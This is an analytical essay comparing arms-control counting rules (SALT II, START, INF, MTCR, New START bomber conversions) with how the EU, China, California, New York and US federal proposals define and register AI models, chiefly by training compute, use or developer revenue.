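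The Air Force also planned to spend $35 million putting strakelets on its 96 B-52Hs. The General Accounting Office objected in *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982). Larger engines already distinguished the B-52H from other B-52s, as Soviet negotiators had recognised, and the Air Force intended to convert all 96, so there would be no unconverted ones to tell apart. On the B-52G, the strakelets also held bigger air inlets for cooling, which the B-52H did not need. The auditors suggested that if the B-52H needed any distinguishing feature, a special marking might be enough.

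That suggestion shows the weakness of the lower standard. A strakelet was only a label and did not enable a bomber to launch anything. An owner who wanted to cheat could therefore convert a bomber and leave the strakelet off, and the other side would have to detect the conversion some other way. A functionally related difference, such as the absence of a bomb bay, is harder to fake but costs more and may make the aircraft unfit for other uses.

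The treaty was clearer about timing. A converted bomber began to count when it left the shop where it was converted. This mattered in November 1986, when the United States finished converting its 131st B-52, which would take it above the limit of 1,320. It had previously dismantled old Poseidon submarines to make room for new cruise missile bombers, but this time it did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. Some officials told reporters that the breach had happened three or four weeks earlier, when crews moved the aircraft outdoors, while others thought it would happen when the bomber flew to its base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With B-52 Conversion, U.S. Will Exceed SALT II Limits This Week*. The treaty's wording favours the earlier date.

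The aircraft landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November. Nobody disputed the count, and the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported strong protest in Congress. President Reagan had decided in May to stop observing the limits. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Poindexter reminded him that the treaty was unratified, that it would have expired by then anyway, and that, in the administration's view, the Soviet Union had already violated it. The visible-difference rule let everyone see that the limit had been crossed but could not prevent it.

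The rule did not work for cruise missiles themselves. Neither external inspection nor monitoring of test flights reliably reveals a cruise missile's range or type of warhead, according to the foreword to a monograph by Huisken on their role in SALT II. Two missiles can have the same shape, with one holding more fuel and the other a heavier warhead. SALT II therefore defined range as the distance a missile could fly in its normal mode until its fuel ran out, and treated every missile of a type as long-range if any one of them had flown more than 600 km.

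### Counting missiles by type

The number of warheads on a ballistic missile also can't be seen from outside, because a nose cone covers them. SALT II listed the largest number of warheads each side had tested on each type of missile and forbade any increase. The Minuteman III, for example, had been tested with seven, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three and promised not to. If a missile declared as having a single warhead had a device for aiming it, the warhead had to weigh at least half of everything the missile could throw. This rule was meant to prevent a state from testing one small warhead and leaving room for several more.

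The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and counted them by attribution. Every deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type. The negotiators set the numbers for bombers well below what the aircraft could hold.

| Weapon | Could carry | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
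| US Trident II submarine missile | 8 or more | 8 |
| Soviet SS-18 land-based missile | 10 | 10 |
| US bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 150) | Up to 20 | 10 |
| Soviet bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 180) | Up to 16 | 8 |
| Heavy bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles | 16 or more, for some types | 1 |

A submarine with 24 Trident II missiles counted as 192 warheads even if the navy had loaded only four on each missile, for a total of 96. Ten B-52s carrying 20 cruise missiles each counted as 100 warheads, although they carried 200. The rules discounted bombers because they take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

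The counting rule for cruise missiles on bombers was also the subject of hard bargaining. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported concern that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff might not fully support ratification unless the dispute over the rule was settled in Washington's favour. Congress was cutting the planned fleet of 132 B-2 stealth bombers, so the Pentagon expected to rely more on cruise missiles, which made the rule more important.

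START allowed a state to lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile by verifiably removing some of them. To keep states from quickly putting the warheads back, the treaty capped these reductions. A state that removed more than two warheads from each missile of a type also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one.

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 applied attribution to a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test and, as in SALT II, a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. If one missile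 of a type had a banned range, the treaty banned every missile of that type.

The INF Treaty did not ban missiles for ships and aircraft, whatever their range. Because engineers often test these missiles from the ground, the treaty let a state test such cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land, as long as it used the launcher only for tests.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. The first test would have been lawful for a naval missile and the second for a short-range army missile. Because both tests used the same type of missile, the treaty's rules banned it.

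Russia denied that the 9M729 had ever flown beyond the limit. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and gave the maximum range as 480 km. Officers said this was 10 km less than the range of an older, permitted missile because the new one had a heavier warhead. They said the factory loaded a fixed amount of fuel, which troops could not change. The United States and several of its allies did not attend. Seeing the canister would not have settled the matter for them, because they needed to see the fuel and the flight records, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

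The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said that one missile had flown more than 1,200 km. If that is accurate, the missile's range is more than twice the 480 km that Russia had claimed. This information came too late to help the treaty, whose rule depended on flight data that only governments held. The United States would not publish its data in full for fear of revealing how it had collected them.

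Russia, in turn, complained about American launchers at a missile defence base in Romania. They belonged to the Mk 41 family, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land-based launchers had never fired a cruise missile and lacked the software and equipment to do so. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, it launched a cruise missile from an Mk 41 on a Californian island, and the missile flew more than 500 km. The Pentagon said the test launcher differed from those in Romania. Even so, the test showed that the ship-based system could be adapted to fire cruise missiles from land without much difficulty, and a rule based on past tests could not have taken that into account.

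### Trading payload for range

Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest export controls, called Category I, cover complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is roughly the distance across the smallest regions where a state might use one.

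A missile flies further with a lighter warhead. To decide whether one qualifies, members therefore have to consider whether it could reach 300 km with 500 kg on board, whatever load the exporter advertises.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. The speed of a single-stage rocket when its fuel runs out, and the distance it then covers, are approximately:

v = u × ln(M₀ ÷ M₁) − L

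R = v² ÷ g

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, M₀ the weight at launch, M₁ the weight once the fuel is gone, L the speed lost to gravity and air resistance, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose u is 2.2 km per second and L is 0.75 km per second. Missile A weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 4,000 kg of fuel, and has an advertised payload of 1,000 kg. Then M₀ is 6,000 kg and M₁ is 2,000 kg, so v is 2.2 × ln 3 − 0.75, or about 1.67 km per second, and R is about 283 km. Missile B is the same design at half the size.

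| Missile and payload | Weight at launch | Weight without fuel | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with 1,000 kg (advertised) | 6,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 283 km |
| A with 500 kg | 5,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 453 km |
| B with 500 kg (advertised) | 3,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 283 km |
| B with 450 kg | 2,950 kg | 950 kg | 310 km |

The brochures for missiles A and B both give a range of 283 km. Missile A is in Category I because it could carry 500 kg much further than 300 km. Missile B is in Category II, where members decide case by case, although a buyer who could build a 450 kg warhead would have a weapon that reaches 310 km.

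Exporters do build missiles like B. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, the Iskander-E, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both limits. The version its own army uses flies about 500 km.

The MTCR's members have also disagreed about how to measure range. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an air-launched cruise missile. The United States objected that it could exceed the Category I limits, partly because such missiles normally fly near the ground but can go farther at high altitude, where a jet engine burns less fuel. The sale went ahead. The members later defined range as the furthest a system can fly with full tanks on its most efficient flight path, ignoring outside restrictions such as the reach of a radio link. An exporter can therefore no longer claim a shorter range because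 the customer is expected to fly the missile low.

The same definition also covers aircraft that nobody would use as missiles. A large surveillance drone can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so for years the United States had to treat exports of its largest drones almost like exports of ballistic missiles. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km per hour as Category II, without waiting for the other members to agree.

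### The New START dispute

The 2010 New START treaty stopped attributing a set number of warheads to each type of missile. Instead, the United States and Russia declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and inspectors checked a sample. Each bomber counted as one warhead. The treaty also limited the number of launchers and bombers, so a state that wanted to keep a bomber for conventional bombing, or a submarine with fewer missiles, had to convert the bomber or the surplus launch tubes to remove them from the count.

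The United States made extensive use of conversion. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data*, attributed its latest reductions to removing the nuclear role of bombers and reducing the launch tubes on Ohio-class submarines. Each of these 14 submarines had 24 tubes, and the Navy deactivated four on each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*, which makes 56. The Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons. When the limits took effect in February 2018, the two sides declared these totals, which the Arms Control Association reported:

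| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 652 | 527 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 779 |

The American total on the last line was exactly at the limit, so it depended on every conversion being valid. Russia said it could not confirm this. A Foreign Ministry statement, which Equipo Nizkor reproduces, relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol about making converted weapons unfit for nuclear use. TASS (2018) reported that by October the ministry said it could not verify that the United States had met the limits. The ministry also objected that Washington had started calling some silos for training launches "training silos", a category that was not in the treaty.

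TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 letter from Russia to Washington that listed the steps in the B-52 conversion. Technicians had removed the switch that enables the nuclear codes, along with its connection box, and covered the spot with a plate. They had also taken out cable connectors and capped the loose wires. On the submarines, the Navy reportedly removed the missile ejection devices and bolted the tube hatches shut. Russia argued that crews could reverse both conversions.

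The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's procedures, that the converted tubes and bombers could not launch nuclear weapons, and that Russian inspectors had been able to examine them. In its view, the treaty required them to be unable to launch nuclear weapons after conversion but did not require the conversion to be permanent.

The two governments largely agreed about what technicians had done to the aircraft but disagreed about what "incapable" meant and who had to be satisfied. The United States considered a bomber without the switch and connectors incapable, because a crew ordered to drop a nuclear bomb that day could not do it. Russia held that a bomber was only temporarily incapable if a workshop could restore it, and that a conversion was incomplete if the other side could not confirm it. The CFE protocols had avoided much of this kind of dispute by listing the parts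 to remove and keeping an aircraft in the count while any state's objection was open. The United States had taken the 97 items out of its New START count while Russia was still objecting.

If Russia was right about all of them, the American total would have been 897 against a limit of 800. The United States would still have met the other two limits. Empty tubes do not count as deployed, so at most the 41 bombers would have been added, raising deployed missiles and bombers from 652 to 693 and warheads from 1,350 to 1,391. The dispute was therefore about how many weapons the United States could bring back later, not how many it had ready in 2018.

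Later evidence supports Russia's claim that the conversions were reversible. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to some B-52s would cost $4.5 million, which is very little for a fleet of heavy bombers (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group, thought the wiring was probably still in place. Congressman Adam Smith, however, expected the work to be expensive. Congress then authorised the Air Force to restore the aircraft once the treaty had expired. In 2026 the Air Force's Global Strike Command said it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it. TWZ counted 76 aircraft in the fleet, 30 of them still limited to conventional weapons. The other 11 converted aircraft were presumably in storage.

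The American count of 800 left out bombers that could return to nuclear service for a modest sum. This doesn't prove that the United States broke the treaty, because a conversion can be both reversible and permitted.

The treaty's consultative commission never settled the question. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and did not resume. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Two years later Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

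New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington for the lack of an extension, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), though the treaty's terms did not provide for another one. In November Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova (2026) reported for Russian state media in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. That aim includes no numerical limits and does not settle how to count a converted bomber.

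### What each rule misses and miscounts

| Rule | Cases | What it misses | What it counts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified removal | CFE trainers and helicopters, New START | Items whose owner can refit the parts | Harmless items held up by another state's objection |
| Visible difference | SALT II bombers | Conversions that leave no outward sign | Unconverted items that look like converted ones |
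| Attribution | START, INF Treaty | Abilities that nobody has tested, or that others have not seen tested | Missiles that carry fewer warheads than their type's number |
| Potential performance | MTCR | Designs just under the line, and upgrades that need new parts | Items that could do the job but that nobody would use for it |

Overcounting harms the owner, who has the information to correct the error. The Air Force fitted strakelets because 67 of its bombers would otherwise have been misclassified. Other states bear the risk of undercounting, and they usually cannot see inside the item. This favours rules that overcount by default and let the owner earn an exemption, as the CFE Treaty did with look-alikes and START with its warhead numbers. Under New START, the burden shifted once the United States had declared its conversions complete, and Russia had to try to show that the bombers could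 be converted back.

Owners stop accepting a rule that overcounts their weapons if it restricts them too much. The START negotiators counted each bomber as carrying about half the cruise missiles it could hold, partly to keep the US military's support, and the United States changed how it applied the MTCR when the rule hindered drone sales.

The four rules would apply unevenly to AI models. A model's weights have no equivalent of a visible difference. Verified removal would be weak if a developer only trained a model to refuse certain requests, because fine-tuning can undo that training, much as a mechanic can refit a switch. Potential performance works for missiles because physics provides a formula for the trade-off between payload and range, but no comparable formula predicts what a model would do inside a better scaffold.

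Attribution fits AI models better. Every copy of a model is identical, so a result from one copy holds for all of them under the same conditions, whereas two missiles of the same type may carry different loads. But attribution would still have its main weakness. Under the INF Treaty, a ballistic missile that had never flown beyond 500 km did not count as capable of doing so. Similarly, if a registry counted a model only at the capability level it had shown, its developer would have a reason not to test for higher levels.

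## What existing AI laws and registries count

Lawmakers have mostly based AI rules on what a system is for, how much compute went into training it, or how much money its developer makes. None of these criteria requires testing the model, so they don't give developers a reason to avoid testing. Of the main AI laws, only the European Union's makes a model's capabilities the legal criterion for reporting, and it presumes those capabilities from compute.

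| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | What the company declares | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Duty formally in force since August 2026; no database yet | Use in a listed field, such as hiring | Its identity, the system and its purpose | Public, except policing and migration |
| EU notification of large models | In force since August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Evidence that the model meets the test | The Commission, which must publish a list of models |
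| Chinese filings | In force since 2022 and 2023 | A public service that could sway opinion | Type of algorithm, self-assessment, safety tests | Regulators, who publish lists of filed services |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | Public; a state office for incidents and internal risks |
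| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, incidents | Public; a state office for incidents |
| US reporting rule of 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological models | Training plans, security, safety tests | Commerce Department |

### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" mainly by their use. Annex III lists eight fields, including education, hiring, policing, border control and the courts. Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems. Most entries will be public. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital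 Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the Commission and certain national authorities will see entries on policing, migration and asylum, and systems that run critical infrastructure go on national lists instead.

The Act applies a purpose test, like "designed, equipped or modified" in the UN Register, but it defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A firm that advertises software for ranking job applicants can't later claim that it never meant the software for hiring. If the firm sells a general chatbot and never mentions hiring, the system stays out of the database until a customer adapts it to that purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

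A system in a listed field can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. Software that files CVs by job reference number might qualify, but software that scores applicants would not. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must still register an exempted system. The CFE Treaty similarly left look-alikes out of its limits but required states to report them.

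In its 2025 package of amendments, the Commission tried to remove this duty to register exempted systems. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, but civil society groups and some legislators called it a potential loophole. The proposal was dropped during negotiations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration of exempted systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but providers no longer have to list on the form the countries where they sell the system or briefly summarize why they consider it exempt.

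An entry will therefore show which exemption a company has claimed but not its reasons, like a look-alike list without interior photographs. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and competitors, who might spot an implausible claim sooner, cannot.

The amendments also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. They did not postpone the duty to register, which depends on those rules and is set out in a separate article. That article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. The Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027, as Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late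 2027*. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a company that wanted to register would have nowhere to do so.

### The EU's list of models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office but does not have to register it. Providers must notify the Commission only of models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by their "high impact capabilities".

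Under Article 51, officials presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers can know this well before training ends, because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, it adds the model to a list that it must publish. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria that include how many people and businesses use the model. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a review after six months.

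The CFE Treaty similarly gave a tank's general description priority over its measurements, but the state that owned a disputed vehicle could block a ruling on it. Under the AI Act, the Commission decides disputed cases. It can also change the compute threshold by an act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. This procedure is far quicker than the UN Register's, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when the amended Act came into force in July 2026.

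The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, or to systems used solely for military or national security purposes. A model that a developer uses only internally will usually fall outside the notification duty too, however capable it is.

### China's filings

China has the longest-running compulsory filings of the regimes in the table, and they don't depend on compute. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Within ten working days of launch, a provider must file the service's name, its field, the type of algorithm, a report assessing its own security and a description for the public.

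China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require the same filing and a security assessment from services that can influence public opinion. In practice, officials review a generative service before it launches. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider should show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed generative services at the end of 2024 and publishes their names.

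A small model in a popular app therefore needs a filing, while a far more capable one that a company uses only for its own research does not. This trigger fits the authorities' main concern, which is what the public reads. Readers would learn little from the filings about which Chinese companies could build a system that finds security flaws.

### Developers in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial training by the developer. The duties depend on the developer's size, but any company that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious safety incidents to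 the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

A company that, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must summarise its risk assessments in its model reports. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. California's is the only regime in force that expressly deals with models a developer keeps for its own staff.

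SB 53 does not create a registry. Companies post the public documents on their own websites, so anyone who wants a list of frontier models has to compile it. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December replaced this definition with California's revenue test. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and they will have to file statements with it identifying themselves and their owners. Those statements would form a register of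 developers, the simplest of the four things an AI registry could list.

These rules would treat four imaginary models as follows:

| Model | EU notification? | Report under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, open weights, strong at mathematics and programming | Not unless the Commission designates it | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sold to the public | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, sold by a company with $200 million in revenue | Yes | A short public report |
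| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used only internally by a company with $5 billion in revenue | Probably not | A public framework, and risk summaries to the state |

The first model could be more useful to a hacker than the second, but no law in the table would reliably bring the first model to a regulator's attention.

### Federal rules and bills in the United States

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that would have created something close to a confidential federal registry. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order defined these models by their capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition covered latent capability, because it included any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such abilities,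 even if the developer had added safeguards.

The order set compute thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until the Commerce Department could write technical conditions. The thresholds differ because one number does not suit every kind of model, much as the UN Register sets a minimum calibre of 75 mm for artillery and 12.5 mm for the guns on armoured vehicles. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

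Congress has not passed a replacement. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the block as aimed at state laws on developing AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought overriding the states would make it do more harm than good.

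Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill's duties vary with the developer's size and include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have set uniform national standards.

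By December there were three main proposals, none of them law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

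A requirement for approval would give developers the kind of reason to dispute the definition that armies had under the CFE Treaty.

### The registry proposals

The laws above only partly match what advocates of a registry wanted. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the case for one in July 2023, when governments knew only what companies chose to tell them. Under its modest proposal, a government would learn who was building the most advanced models, and a developer that avoided filing a simple form would attract attention.

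Their plan would legally require developers to tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not to hand over the model. The threshold would combine size with capabilities and be set slightly above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Using or selling an unregistered model would be illegal. A developer that filed deceptive information could lose its registration and therefore its customers.

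A later proposal by McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues kept most of this and filled in the details. It excluded licensing and safety standards, on the principle that a registry should mostly collect information that developers already have. Its threshold would be high enough to exclude every model released before September 2024.

| Proposal | Closest provision in law |
|---|---|
| Compulsory declaration of models above a size threshold | EU notification above 10²⁵ FLOP |
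| Confidential details of size, data and capabilities | Documents that EU providers must give the AI Office on request |
| Ban on using unregistered models | EU public bodies may not use unregistered high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Fines as a share of turnover | EU fines of up to 3 percent for providers of general-purpose models |
| Updates twice a year | None; California's summaries of internal risks are more frequent but narrower |
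| Company contact for legal papers | EU representatives for foreign providers; New York's statements from 2027 |

Most of the adopted parts are European and are scattered across the AI Act. Hadfield and colleagues had criticised the 2023 draft of the Act for requiring developers to put details of their models in a public database. The final Act moved in the direction they wanted. It requires a public list of the most advanced models, with protection for trade secrets, and keeps the technical documents confidential.

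The ban on using unregistered models has made the least progress, although both proposals relied on it. It would have served the same purpose as inspections under the CFE Treaty, because a developer that did not register would lose customers. The EU applies the ban only to high-risk uses by public bodies, so it would not help to find an undeclared general-purpose model.

### Training compute as a calibre

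These laws use training compute to define what they cover, much as arms registers use calibre and weight. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question in the summer of 2023, found compute attractive because it is easy to measure and, among models of the same type, closely correlated with ability. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small companies without a separate rule.

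A common approximation for language models shows how simple the measurement can be:

Training compute ≈ 6 × (weights used for each token) × (number of tokens)

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each token (a word or part of one) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

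A model's training compute is harder to measure exactly than the bore of a gun. The total depends, for example, on whether it includes later training and the computing used to generate training data. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so two honest companies could put the same model on different sides of the threshold. The problem resembles deciding whether to weigh a tank with its removable armour, and clear counting rules can mostly solve it.

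A more serious difficulty is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year, whereas a 100 mm gun fires much the same shell as it did in 1990. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once required 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. New models with that ability could fall outside California's definition almost at once, and outside the EU's soon after.

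Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, widens the gap between training compute and capability. DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. V3 solved 39 percent of a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, and R1 solved 80 percent, about the same as OpenAI's leading model at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the extra training took about a fifth as much compute as training V3. R1's total was still about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, like the first model in the table of imaginary cases.

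Compute used at run time does not count towards the thresholds. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent on a set of visual puzzles with a limited computing budget and 88 percent with about 170 times as much compute. The training compute was the same both times, so a register based on it would have recorded the same figure despite the difference in performance.

Ranking models by training compute can place a weaker model above a stronger one, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning.

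The number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, up from one or two when GPT-4 appeared. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 above that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. A registrar would have to process more and more entries, many for models that were no longer remarkable, and the registry would still miss some capable models.

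Developers may also try to stay under the threshold. Toner and Fist compared this with an American rule that requires banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and the small model's own compute may be far below the limit. New York's original bill tried to prevent this by counting models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

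Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and should not by itself determine what a developer must do. On this view, missing a model is tolerable if regulators have other ways to find it. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to work well even as a first filter.

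Much of the disagreement is about what the registry is for. Toner and Fist pointed out that "frontier" can mean the models that push beyond anything built before, or any model above a certain level of risk. A compute threshold suits the first meaning, because new abilities have tended to appear first in large, expensive models, and a threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the list short. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Compute suits the second meaning badly, because a government that relies on it to find everyone who can build a system able to break into power stations will miss more of them each year as such systems become cheaper to build.

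A moving threshold would drop older models that are still as dangerous as they were. The US government made a similar change when it raised the performance limits in its computer export controls because ordinary machines had reached the old ones.

### Counting companies instead

Some critics would regulate companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. The rules would cover such a company whatever the size of its latest model, so it could not escape them by training a model just below a threshold. They would also cover its internal models and security, which rules about released products tend to miss. And a government can check a company's accounts without understanding how it trains its models.

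Whether a law measures a developer's size by revenue or spending can change which companies it covers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It could have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and still counted as a small developer under SB 53 because it had no significant revenue. A spending test would have counted it as large. Revenue is easier to audit, though, and a company can argue about which of its costs belong to AI research.

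Neither test covers a capable model that a small company made cheaply, or one that somebody improved after downloading its weights. Company size is also an odd guide to danger if the registry exists because powerful abilities are spreading. Companies could avoid a test based on who holds a model by reassigning the model, as the Soviet Union did when it assigned tanks to its navy. California counts the revenue of affiliates for this reason.

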